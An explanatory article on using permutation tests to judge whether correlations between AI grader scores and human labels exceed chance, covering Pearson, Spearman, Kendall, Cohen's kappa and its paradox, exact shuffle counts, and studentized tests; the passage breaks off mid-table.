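# Permutation tests for correlations between model scores and human labels

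## Labels, correlation and two meanings of chance

A permutation test is a way to judge whether a relationship in a set of data could be due to chance. The analyst measures the relationship, shuffles one side of the data many times to break it, and counts how often the shuffled data show a relationship at least as strong as the original. Statisticians have used the method since the 1930s. Researchers now also use it in artificial intelligence, where developers let large language models (programs that generate text) grade the output of other models because human graders are slow and expensive. Before anyone relies on such a grader, someone has to compare its scores with people's, usually by calculating a correlation.

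Suppose three people and a model each grade the same six answers from a customer-service chatbot from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent).

| Answer | Three people | Their average | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | 5 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4 |
| C | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 | 5 |
| D | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 | 4 |
| E | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 4 |
| F | 1, 2, 1 | 1.33 | 3 |

The two right-hand columns roughly rise and fall together. But with only six answers, the match could be luck, since a model that assigned grades without regard to quality would occasionally produce a column like this one.

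### Items, human labels and model scores

An *item* is one thing that gets a label. Here each item is an answer, but elsewhere it may be a word or a summary. The *human label* is the category or score that a person gives the item, or the average of several people's scores. The *model score* is the category or number that the AI model gives the same item.

Averaging is common because single ratings are noisy. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), three people rated a model's interpretations of interview excerpts from 1 to 5, and the reliability of one person's ratings lay between 0.49 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no noise at all. The standard formula for the reliability of an average lifts those figures to between 0.74 and 0.78 for three raters, so the researchers used the mean. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*,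 went further and had nine people score each of 300 chatbot responses from 0 to 100. With $H_{ij}$ for the score that person $j$ gave response $i$, the human label is

$$H_i = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9} H_{ij}.$$

Averaging makes no sense for labels without an order, such as "safe" and "unsafe", so researchers usually take the majority label. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used the majority label for judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, and the median (the middle grade) for grades on a scale.

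### Three correlation coefficients

A correlation coefficient condenses the two columns into one number between −1 and 1. Write $n$ for the number of items. Let $a_i$ be the human label of item $i$ minus the average human label, and $b_i$ its model score minus the average model score. Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum b_i^2}}.$$

Each item adds a product to the numerator. The product is positive when the human label and the model score are both above their own averages or both below them, and negative when one is above and the other below. The denominator rescales the sum. For the six answers, the numerator is 3.67 and the denominator is 4.69, so $r$ is 0.78.

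Spearman's correlation, $\rho$, is Pearson's formula with ranks in place of the scores. Items with the same score share the average of the ranks they take up: the model gave three answers a 4, these occupy ranks 2, 3 and 4 from the bottom, and so each gets rank 3. The result here is 0.77. Many textbooks print a shortcut,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. It is exact only when no two items tie. On the six answers it gives 0.79, a small error that grows with the number of ties.

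Kendall's tau compares answers in pairs, and six answers make 15 pairs. The people and the model ranked the same answer higher in 10 pairs and disagreed in one (B and C). In the other four, the model gave both answers the same grade. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, here 9, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives 0.60. The usual version, tau-b, uses a smaller divisor to allow for ties and gives 0.70.

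Which coefficient to use depends on the labels. Pearson's $r$ uses the distances between scores, so it suits scores on which the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5, and a few extreme items can dominate it. Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's tau need only an order, which is why *Play Favorites* (2025) used Spearman's coefficient, with the correction for ties, on graded labels. However, ranking can turn a trivial gap into a full step, and *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) points out that the difference between a 1.01 and a 1.02 has no psychological meaning.

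Ties are a bigger problem. If a model grades 100 items from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a grade, and Elangovan and colleagues warn that statisticians dispute how well rank correlations handle this. Averaging several people's grades helps a little, because three people using a five-point scale can produce 13 different averages, as Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*. It does not help when nearly every item gets a 5. In SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries graded by three experts, the tie ratio was 0.10 for coherence but 0.67 for consistency, where the average grade was close to the maximum. Gao and colleagues also compared the coefficients across six datasets and 32 automatic graders. Overall, Pearson's $r$ separated better graders from worse ones most sharply and Kendall's tau least, although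 the gaps were modest.

None of the three coefficients depends on the overall level of the scores. The model in the table averages 4.17 and the people average 3.00, and if the model added another point to every grade (and the scale allowed a 6), the correlations would not change.

### Agreement between raters who favour the same category

The word "chance" has two meanings in this subject, and people often confuse them. *Chance agreement* is the matches that two raters get only because both prefer the same category. *Sampling luck* is the accident of which items are in the sample.

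Take chance agreement first, with a model and a person who sort messages into "safe" and "unsafe". Each calls 90% of the messages safe. If their decisions have nothing to do with each other, both choose "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of messages and both choose "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They agree on 82% without any common insight. An observed agreement of 84% therefore looks impressive and is nearly worthless. Cohen's kappa, the standard correction, expresses the surplus over the baseline as a share of the largest surplus possible:

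$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84-0.82}{1-0.82} = 0.11,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from unrelated raters with the same habits. Correlation has this correction built in, because unrelated raters average a correlation of zero whatever their habits. Code "safe" as 0 and "unsafe" as 1, and Pearson's $r$ for these two raters is also 0.11.

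The University of York's teaching note *Cohen's Kappa* gives an example in which one observer says "No" in 80 of 100 cases and another says "No" in all 100. They agree on 80% of cases, but kappa is exactly zero. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, kappa also fell to 0.000 on subsets where one annotator used only the dominant label.

Kappa irritates many researchers for this reason. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of their labels, but their overall kappa was 0.067 because almost every label was "correct". *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* compares two cases with agreement on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa is 0.18 when 52 of the matches are "yes" and one is "no", and 0.77 when the matches split 27 to 26. This is usually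 called the kappa paradox, and *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) attributes it to the formula. When one category dominates, $p_e$ gets close to $p_o$, and a tiny change in either one changes kappa a lot.

Alternatives exist, and they differ only in the baseline. PABAK (the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa) fixes it at 0.5 for two categories. Gwet's AC1 uses $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall share of one category. The two message raters come out like this:

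| Coefficient | Baseline | Value at 84% agreement | Value for unrelated raters (82%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| AC1 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

By the rule of thumb in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), where values above 0.6 are acceptable and above 0.8 strong, the same data range from far below acceptable to strong depending on the row. The last column matters most. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, stress that each baseline comes from a model of how people label, and that AC1 and PABAK can be positive even when raters decide independently. They advise researchers to choose the main coefficient before seeing the results and to report the raw agreement beside it. Kappa is more useful for testing whether a model's labels are related to people's, because its expected value is zero when raters are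 unrelated. A low kappa with high agreement often means that the sample has too few rare cases to show whether anyone can identify them.

Kappa also reflects differences in score level, which correlation ignores. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and trained human raters graded workplace documents. On one task, the model's totals had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with the human averages, but the model averaged 13.8 points and the human raters 9.6. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was −0.41 against one rater and −0.26 against the other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 model graders on both measures. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human labels, but only 27 of those also reached the top tier on kappa.

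### Luck in a finite sample

None of this accounts for sampling luck. Suppose the two message raters label 100 messages. Each calls 10 unsafe, and they have 2 of those in common, where unrelated raters would average 1. If one rater's "unsafe" labels were reassigned to messages at random, the raters would have two or more unsafe messages in common about 26% of the time. Now suppose they label 1,000 messages. Each calls 100 unsafe, and they have 20 in common, where unrelated raters would average 10. Random reassignment would produce 20 or more in common only about once in a thousand tries. Kappa is 0.11 in both cases, but only the larger sample gives much reason to think the agreement isn't a fluke. This random reassignment is a simple example of a permutation test.

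The issue matters most when correlations are small. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model grader's scores had a correlation of 0.575 with the average of three human raters on an image task, but only 0.171 on outreach messages and 0.156 on inventing acronyms. Nobody can tell from 0.156 alone whether the grader has a slight ability to recognize good acronyms or none.

Suppose the three people and the model from the opening example grade 50 chatbot answers instead of six, and Pearson's $r$ is 0.25.

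The *null hypothesis* is the uninteresting explanation under test. Here it is independence, which means that an answer's model score gives no information about its human label.

The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A textbook formula that assumes bell-shaped scores gives 0.08, so if the model's scores were unrelated to the labels, about 8 in 100 samples of 50 answers would show a correlation of at least 0.25 in either direction. The p-value is not the probability that the scores are unrelated to the labels.

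The *significance level* is the p-value threshold the analyst sets beforehand, usually 0.05. A p-value of 0.08 is not significant at the 0.05 level. The choice of 0.05 is mostly habit. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, recount the statistician George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach 0.05 because scientists and journals use it, and that scientists use it because they learned it in college.

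A *false positive* is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. At a level of 0.05, a valid test has at most a 5% chance of giving a false positive for a model whose scores are unrelated to the human labels. A *false negative* is a nonsignificant result when the scores do follow the labels. If this model's scores do follow the labels, the p-value of 0.08 has led to a false negative.

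*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. If the true correlation is 0.3, a test on 50 answers detects it about 56% of the time. The test needs about 85 answers to reach 80% power, the conventional target.

In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a model judge accepted or rejected machine-written texts, and people then saw pairs of one accepted and one rejected text and chose the more trustworthy. The two annotators agreed on 46 pairs, and they chose the accepted text in 29 of these, which is 63% compared with the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.10). If the true rate is 63%, a test on 46 pairs at the 0.05 level would detect it only about one time in three, and 80% power would take roughly 115 pairs. People in the same study also rated 180 texts one by one, and the accepted texts scored 0.287 points higher (p = 0.038). The judge's decisions probably do track human trust a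 little, and the paired comparison was too small to show it.

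## Building the null distribution by shuffling labels

Randomly reassigning one rater's "unsafe" labels, as in the example of the two message raters, works for any *test statistic*, meaning any number computed from two columns of scores. Here the test statistic is usually a correlation. The values it takes when the null hypothesis is true form its *null distribution*. The textbook formula gets that distribution by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. A permutation test builds it from the scores themselves by repeatedly shuffling the observed labels across the items, and the result is a *shuffled-label null*.

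### The procedure

1. Fix the test statistic and the direction of the test. A one-sided test counts only correlations at least as high as the real one. A two-sided test also counts negative correlations that are at least as strong.
2. Compute the statistic on the real pairs of human labels and model scores.
3. Leave the model scores where they are and assign the human labels to the items in a new order.
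4. Compute the statistic again, in exactly the same way.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. With few items, go through every possible order. With many, draw a large random sample of orders.
6. Find the share of arrangements, the real one included, whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one. This share is the *permutation p-value*.

With $n$ items there are $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ orders. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real statistic and $T_\pi$ the statistic after the labels have taken the order $\pi$, the one-sided p-value over all orders is

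$$p = \frac{\text{number of orders } \pi \text{ with } T_\pi \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{n!}.$$

A two-sided test compares $|T_\pi|$ with $|T_{\text{obs}}|$ instead.

The direction of a one-sided test has to be chosen before looking at the data because it can decide whether the result is significant. In the example of 50 chatbot answers with a correlation of 0.25, the two-sided p-value was 0.08, but the one-sided value is 0.04, below the usual 0.05 threshold. An analyst who looks at the sign of the correlation and then picks the matching side will find a "significant" result for 10% of models whose scores are unrelated to the labels. A one-sided test is reasonable if a negative correlation would lead to the same decision as a correlation of zero. This is normally true for a model grader, since one that ranks answers backwards would also be rejected.

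Step 3 shuffles only one column because a correlation depends on which label is paired with which score, not on the order of the rows. Yu and Hutson (2020), in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, describe the common version of the test as shuffling both columns separately, but this gives the same null distribution. With five items, shuffling both gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations, and each of the 120 possible pairings occurs in exactly 120 of them. For the same reason, either column can be the one shuffled.

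Shuffling also keeps each column's values the same and changes only how they are paired. In the opening example, the model still has two 5s, three 4s and a 3 after every shuffle. If an analyst instead compared the real grader with an imaginary one that picks every grade from 1 to 5 with equal probability, the two would differ both in their link to the other column and in how they use the scale, and a low p-value would not show which difference produced it. Keeping the values fixed also saves computation, because the averages and the denominator of Pearson's formula stay the same in every shuffle, so the computer only has to recalculate the sum of the products.

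### A complete count for five items

Suppose a person ranks five answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. The model has swapped the first two. The squared rank differences add up to 2, and there are no ties, so the shortcut formula is exact:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9.$$

There are 5! = 120 arrangements, few enough to count by hand. It is easiest to keep the human ranks in order and rearrange the model's. Only one arrangement, 1 2 3 4 5, gives a correlation of 1. To get 0.9 the squared differences must add up to 2, which happens only when two neighbouring ranks trade places. There are four ways to do this:

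- 2 1 3 4 5 (the real one)
- 1 3 2 4 5
- 1 2 4 3 5
- 1 2 3 5 4

Five of the 120 arrangements have a correlation of 0.9 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 5/120 = 0.042. Reversing the order of any arrangement flips the sign of its correlation, so another five have a correlation of −0.9 or less. The two-sided p-value is therefore 10/120 = 0.083.

*Triangle T(n,v) read by rows*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists the counts for the whole distribution. The upper half is below, and the lower half is its mirror image.

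| Spearman's ρ | Arrangements | Arrangements with at least this ρ | Share of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 5 | 0.042 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 8 | 0.067 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 14 | 0.117 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 21 | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 27 | 0.225 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 41 | 0.342 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 47 | 0.392 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 57 | 0.475 |
| 0.0 | 6 | 63 | 0.525 |

With five items, a rank correlation of at least 0.5 arises by chance more than a fifth of the time. At the 0.05 level, a two-sided test on five items can be significant only if the two rankings match perfectly or are exact opposites. With four items, even those results aren't significant, because 2 of the 24 arrangements are that extreme, which gives a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083.

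The table applies to any five items without ties, since the ranks are then always 1 to 5. Ties, or raw scores in place of ranks, change the null distribution from one data set to the next. The six chatbot answers from the opening example show how this works. Their 720 orders produce only 60 different columns of model scores, because swapping two 5s or two 4s changes nothing, and each column comes up 12 times. Pearson's $r$ was 0.78. Three of the 60 columns reach that value:

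- the real one, with the 5s on A and C and the 3 on F
- the 5s on A and B and the 3 on F
- the 5s on A and B and the 3 on E

The one-sided p-value is 3/60 = 0.05 and the two-sided one is 0.10, so luck remains a plausible explanation.

A two-sided p-value isn't always double the one-sided one. Pitman, in *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference*, a set of lecture notes, works through five pairs of measurements:

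| Pair | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Pearson's $r$ is −0.87. Of the 120 arrangements, five have a correlation at least this negative, but only one has a positive correlation at least this strong, because the X values bunch at the low end and the Y values don't mirror them. The two-sided p-value is therefore 6/120 = 0.05. Doubling the one-sided p-value of 5/120 would give 0.083.

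### Why the false positive rate stays within the level

Labels are *exchangeable* if swapping them between items leaves their joint probability unchanged. If this holds and the null hypothesis of independence is true, then, given the observed scores and labels, all $n!$ ways of pairing them were equally likely, and the real pairing is one random draw from the $n!$.

Now work out the p-value that each of the $n!$ pairings would have received if it had been the real one. Let $\alpha$ be the significance level and let $k$ be the number of pairings with a p-value of $\alpha$ or less. Among these $k$ pairings, pick the one with the lowest statistic. All $k$ of them, itself included, have a statistic at least as high, so its p-value is at least $k/n!$. But its p-value is also at most $\alpha$. Hence

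$$\frac{k}{n!} \le \alpha.$$

The real pairing is a random draw, so the probability that it is one of the $k$ is $k/n!$, which is at most $\alpha$. This is true whatever values the columns contain, so it is also true on average over all the columns the analyst might have collected.

This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, the number of items or the type of statistic. The false positive rate therefore stays at or below the significance level for Kendall's tau on twelve items, just as it does for Pearson's $r$ on a thousand. This limit applies only to false positives, so a test on five items can meet it and still miss nearly every real relationship.

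Often the rate is below the level. In the five-item example $\alpha = 0.05$ allows 6 of the 120 pairings, but 5 reach 0.9 and the next 3 all sit at 0.8, so the test rejects the null hypothesis for 5 and its false positive rate is 4.2%. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, present a way to use up the remainder, which goes back to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1952. The analyst always rejects at 0.9 or above, and at 0.8 rejects with a probability of

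$$\frac{120 \times 0.05 - 5}{3} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The false positive rate is then exactly 5%. Few people do this in practice. One reason is that the outcome may depend on a random decision, which makes the test harder to reproduce (Hemerik and Goeman, 2017, *Exact testing with random permutations*). Two analysts with the same data could report opposite results.

### Exchangeable labels and complete sets of shuffles

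Labels can be exchangeable without being independent. If a person ranks five answers from 1 to 5, the labels depend on each other, because no two answers can have the same rank. Yu and Hutson put the correlation between the ranks of two items at about $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.25 for five items. The ranks are still exchangeable as long as no item was more likely than another to get a particular rank. The same goes for labels from a person told to mark exactly ten answers in a hundred as excellent.

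Labels are not exchangeable when structure in the data ties particular labels to particular items. For example, several answers to the same easy question will tend to get high labels together. Such groups need a *restricted shuffle*, which swaps labels only within set groups or moves whole groups together.

The argument about the count of $k$ also requires comparing each of the $n!$ pairings with the same list of pairings. The full set of reorderings guarantees this because it is a *group*, meaning that it contains the reordering that changes nothing, every reordering in it can be undone by one in the set, and doing one after another always gives a reordering that is also in the set. Applying all the reorderings to any pairing therefore produces the same $n!$ pairings.

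Hemerik and Goeman stress that a set without this structure can produce far too many or far too few false positives. Their example is the *balanced permutation*, which researchers have used to compare two groups of measurements. If each group has ten members, a balanced permutation builds two new groups, each with five members from each old group. Tests that use balanced permutations give too many false positives, although the idea is intuitive because such a shuffle mixes the groups as thoroughly as possible. Balanced permutations lack the required structure because the real grouping is not balanced with respect to itself, and applying one balanced permutation after another can give an unbalanced one.

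With correlations, too, the null distribution should include arrangements in which some items keep their original scores, though an analyst might think a proper shuffle gives every item a new one. Dropping those arrangements leaves 44 of the 120 for the five ranked answers. None of the 44 reaches a correlation of 0.9, because the five arrangements that reach it all leave at least one item with its original rank. Adding the real arrangement to these 44 gives a p-value of 1/45 = 0.022, about half the correct 0.042. The shortcut also breaks the guarantee on false positives, because at the 0.05 level it would reject the null hypothesis for 7 of the 120 equally likely pairings, a rate of 5.8%. The test that uses all 120 arrangements rejects for 5.

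### The mean and spread of the shuffled correlation

Anyone can work out the centre and the width of the shuffled-label null without running a single shuffle. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ again be the human label and the model score of item $i$ minus their averages, and let $A = \sum a_i^2$ and $B = \sum b_i^2$. After a shuffle, item $i$ has a randomly chosen label $a_{\pi(i)}$, and the correlation is

$$r_\pi = \frac{S}{\sqrt{AB}}, \qquad S = \sum_i a_{\pi(i)}\, b_i.$$

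Each item is equally likely to receive any of the $n$ labels, so the average of $a_{\pi(i)}$ over all shuffles is the average of the $a$'s, which is zero. The averages of $S$ and $r_\pi$ are therefore also zero.

For the variance, expand $S^2$. It contains a term $a_{\pi(i)} a_{\pi(j)} b_i b_j$ for every pair of positions $i$ and $j$. When $i = j$, the average of $a_{\pi(i)}^2$ is $A/n$. When $i \ne j$, the two labels are two different members of the list, and the average of their product is

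$$\frac{\sum_{k \ne l} a_k a_l}{n(n-1)} = \frac{\left(\sum a_k\right)^2 - \sum a_k^2}{n(n-1)} = \frac{-A}{n(n-1)}.$$

It is negative because one item's high label leaves lower ones for the rest. The $b$'s also add up to zero, so by the same reasoning $\sum_{i \ne j} b_i b_j = -B$. Put these together:

$$E(S^2) = \frac{A}{n}\,B + \frac{-A}{n(n-1)}\,(-B) = \frac{AB}{n-1}.$$

Dividing by $AB$ gives the variance of the shuffled correlation,

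$$\operatorname{Var}(r_\pi) = \frac{1}{n-1}.$$

The formula doesn't depend on the label or score values. It is exact for Pearson's $r$ on any two columns that aren't constant, and for Spearman's $\rho$ with or without ties, since that is Pearson's formula on ranks. It does not apply to Kendall's tau. For the five-item table, squaring each correlation, multiplying by its count and dividing the total by the 120 arrangements gives 0.25, matching the formula's value of 1/4.

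With 100 items, the correlations from shuffled labels have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{99}$, or about 0.10. When the number of items $n$ is large, the null distribution is usually close to a normal distribution, which has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The one-sided 5% cutoff is then about 0.165.

| Items | Standard deviation of the shuffled correlation | One-sided 5% cutoff |
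|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.143 | 0.235 |
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.165 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.052 |

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reports two small correlations, 0.171 and 0.156. On 100 items, 0.171 would just pass the one-sided cutoff and 0.156 would just miss it. On 400 items, both would pass easily.

### Shuffling and the t-test

Statistical software usually tests a correlation with the formula

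$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and looks up the result in Student's t distribution with $n - 2$ degrees of freedom, a bell-like curve whose tails get thinner as $n$ grows. This is the textbook formula behind the p-value of 0.08 for the 50 chatbot answers. For a fixed $n$, $t$ rises whenever $r$ rises. A permutation test on $t$ therefore gives the same p-value as one on $r$, and the two methods differ only in the null distribution they use.

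The t-test's null distribution is correct if the two columns are independent and bell-shaped. Converted from $t$ to $r$, it is a smooth curve with height proportional to $(1 - r^2)^{n/2 - 2}$. It has mean 0 and variance $1/(n-1)$, the same as the shuffled correlation, so any disagreement between the methods comes from the shape. Pitman showed that the shapes nearly match when two quantities are small. The first is the product of the two columns' skewnesses, divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The second is the product of their excess kurtoses (a measure of how heavy the tails are compared with a bell curve), divided by $n$. Because these are products, a lopsided column does little harm if the other is symmetric.

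Yu and Hutson object to any use of the t-test on Spearman's $\rho$, since ranks can never follow the joint normal distribution it assumes. When the columns are independent, this violation often has little effect. In their simulations with ten pairs of independent, normally distributed values, the false positive rate at the 5% level was 4.98% for the t-test on ranks and 4.95% for the permutation test.

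Two situations do cause trouble. One is a very small sample, where the real null distribution consists of a few lumps and the smooth curve runs between them. The other is a rare category in both columns. Suppose a person and a model each call 5 of 100 messages unsafe and have 2 of these in common. The correlation is 0.37, and the skewness quantity is 1.7, which is far from small. Shuffling gives only a handful of possible values. In 77% of shuffles the two have no unsafe message in common ($r = -0.05$), in 21% they have one ($r = 0.16$), and in 1.9% they have two or more ($r \ge 0.37$). The variance is still exactly 1/99, but the distribution looks nothing like a bell. Here are the two-sided p-values from both methods:

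| Data | Correlation | Shuffling | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ranked answers | ρ = 0.90 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| Six chatbot answers | r = 0.78 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| Pitman's five pairs | r = −0.87 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| 100 messages, 5 unsafe in each column | r = 0.37 | 0.019 | 0.0002 |

For the messages, the t-test overstates the evidence about a hundredfold. Safety labels often look like this, with a few bad cases among many harmless ones, and the permutation test is then worth the extra computing. With a few hundred items and grades spread over the scale, the two methods will rarely differ enough to matter.

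### Fisher, Pitman and Dwass

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea in *The Design of Experiments* in 1935. In his best-known example, as Ritzwoller and colleagues retell it, one of Fisher's colleagues said she could tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared four cups of each kind and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so her chance of getting them all right by guessing was 1/70, or 0.014. The calculation is the same as for the unsafe messages, with the true order of pouring as one column and her answers as the other.

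Fisher also reanalysed an experiment in which Charles Darwin grew 15 pairs of maize plants, one of each pair from a cross-fertilized parent and one from a self-fertilized parent. The cross-fertilized plants were taller by 314 eighths of an inch in total. If the type of parent made no difference, swapping the labels within a pair would only flip the sign of that pair's difference. There are $2^{15}$ = 32,768 ways to choose which pairs to swap, and about 5% of them give a total difference at least as large in either direction.

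Edwin Pitman extended the method to correlations in 1937, using the $n!$ pairings described above. His lecture notes explain the logic as a detective story in which the statistician is suspected of attaching meaningless labels to things and making it look as if something had happened. The investigator reconstructs the crime, varying only the labelling and keeping everything else the same. Pitman wrote that "the null hypothesis is that the statistician is guilty", so a significant result is an acquittal.

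The notes also separate two uses of the test. Fisher shuffled the cups himself, so he knew that every order was equally likely. Pitman called this the closed form of the test. In the open form, nobody randomized the sample, and the analyst relies on an assumption about where it came from. Annotation studies fall under this less secure form because no one assigns human labels to chatbot answers at random. All pairings are equally likely under the null hypothesis only if the labels are exchangeable, and the analyst has to defend that assumption from the way the items were collected.

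For decades, permutation tests were held back by the amount of calculation they required, since even ten items can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. According to Pitman's notes, Eden and Yates had tried sampling as early as 1933, on a field trial with eight blocks of five plots, which had more than 300 trillion possible arrangements. Hemerik and Goeman credit Meyer Dwass with first proposing, in 1957, a test that uses a random sample of the permutations. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that such a test still limits false positives if the sample includes the real arrangement.

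## What the shuffled distribution can and cannot tell

Shuffling shows how the correlation would be distributed if scores and labels were independent. Most people who run the test want to answer a narrower question, whether higher model scores go with higher human labels. Scores and labels can be uncorrelated but still related in some other way. When they are, the usual permutation test at the 5% level can find a significant correlation far more than 5% of the time, and collecting more items doesn't fix this.

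### A label with a random sign

Suppose an item's model score $X$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a fair coin toss decides whether its human label $Y$ is $X$ or $-X$. The product $XY$ is equally likely to be $X^2$ or $-X^2$, so it averages zero. Since $X$ also has mean 0, the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is zero. But the label still depends on the score. An item with a score of 2 has a label of 2 or −2, never one near 0.

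A grader like this can detect that an answer is unusual but not whether it is unusually good or bad, so it is unsuitable for ranking answers.

The numerator of Pearson's $r$ is a sum of products. In the real data, a score and its label always have the same magnitude, so each product is $\pm X^2$ and has variance $E(X^4) = 3$. After a shuffle, a large score is usually paired with a middling label, and the variance of a product is only $E(X^2)\,E(Y^2) = 1$. With $n$ items, the true standard deviation of the correlation is therefore about $\sqrt{3/n}$, while the shuffled one is about $\sqrt{1/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level has its cutoff at 1.96 shuffled standard deviations, which is only $1.96/\sqrt{3} = 1.13$ true standard deviations, so the test rejects the null hypothesis in 26% of samples.

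Rejecting independence is correct here, because the columns aren't independent. But the analyst would be wrong to conclude that the correlation is positive or negative, because its true value is zero. About 13% of samples give a significant positive correlation, and another 13% give a significant negative one.

The problem also occurs with scores that aren't bell-shaped. Suppose the labels run from 1 to 5, with 5% of answers at each end, 20% at 2 and at 4, and half at 3, and the grader gives each answer either its true grade or the mirror image (a 1 for a 5, a 2 for a 4) with equal probability. The test then rejects about 27% of the time in large samples. If all five grades are equally common, it rejects about 13% of the time, because the extreme grades are no longer rare. The problem disappears when each column has only two categories, because zero correlation then means that the share of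 items both raters call "unsafe" equals the product of their separate shares, which is exactly independence.

DiCiccio and Romano (2015), in *Robust Permutation Tests For Correlation And Regression Coefficients*, worked out the general case. If the true correlation is zero, the variance of $\sqrt{n}\,r$ in large samples is

$$\tau^2 = \frac{E\left[(X-\mu_X)^2 (Y-\mu_Y)^2\right]}{\sigma_X^2\,\sigma_Y^2},$$

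where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the two columns. (The symbol has nothing to do with Kendall's tau.) Shuffling always gives a variance of about 1. The random-sign example has $\tau^2 = 3$, but DiCiccio and Romano show that $\tau^2$ can be anything from zero to infinity, so the false positive rate for zero correlation can come close to 100%.

The test's rejection rate when the true correlation is zero can also fall far below 5%. If the points lie evenly around a circle, extreme scores go with middling labels, and $\tau^2$ is 1/2. In DiCiccio and Romano's simulations with 100 such points, the ordinary permutation test rejected only 0.4% of the time. On data like this, the test would miss a real but weak correlation far more often than it should.

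### The studentized correlation

DiCiccio and Romano's remedy is to divide the correlation by an estimate of its own standard error, which statisticians call *studentizing*. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ again the human label and model score of item $i$ minus their averages, the statistic is

$$S = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,r}{\hat\tau}, \qquad \hat\tau^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum a_i^2 b_i^2}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum a_i^2\right)\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum b_i^2\right)}.$$

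Most of this cancels, and what remains is easy to compute:

$$S = \frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2 b_i^2}}.$$

The only other change to the procedure is that the analyst has to recompute the denominator in every shuffle. Dividing every correlation by the value from the real data would not change their order, so the p-value would stay the same. In the random-sign example, $\hat\tau$ is about 1.73 on the real data and about 1 on shuffled data, so the division shrinks the real statistic and barely changes the shuffled ones.

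The six chatbot answers from the opening example show this effect. The products $a_i b_i$ add up to 3.67, and answers A and F contribute 3.33 of that. The denominator is 2.42, so $S$ is 1.52. Of the 60 possible columns of model scores, 8 give an $S$ at least this high, while 3 give an $r$ at least as high as the real one. The one-sided p-value rises from 0.05 with $r$ to 0.13 with $S$, because a sum that comes mostly from two answers is weak evidence of a general trend.

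If the columns are independent, the studentized test keeps the ordinary test's guarantee on false positives, because the counting argument behind that guarantee works for any statistic. Its false positive rate for the hypothesis of zero correlation also approaches the chosen level as the sample grows, provided the tails of both columns are light enough for their fourth moments to be finite.

Yu and Hutson applied the same formula to ranks, which gives a studentized test for Spearman's $\rho$. The table below shows how often each version rejected at the 5% level with 200 items and a true correlation of zero. The Pearson tests are two-sided and the Spearman tests one-sided.

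| Coefficient | Data | Ordinary shuffle | Studentized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Independent, bell-shaped | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Pearson | Round cloud with heavy tails | 16.4% | 5.7% |
| Pearson | Sum and difference of two heavy-tailed numbers | 29.0% | 7.0% |
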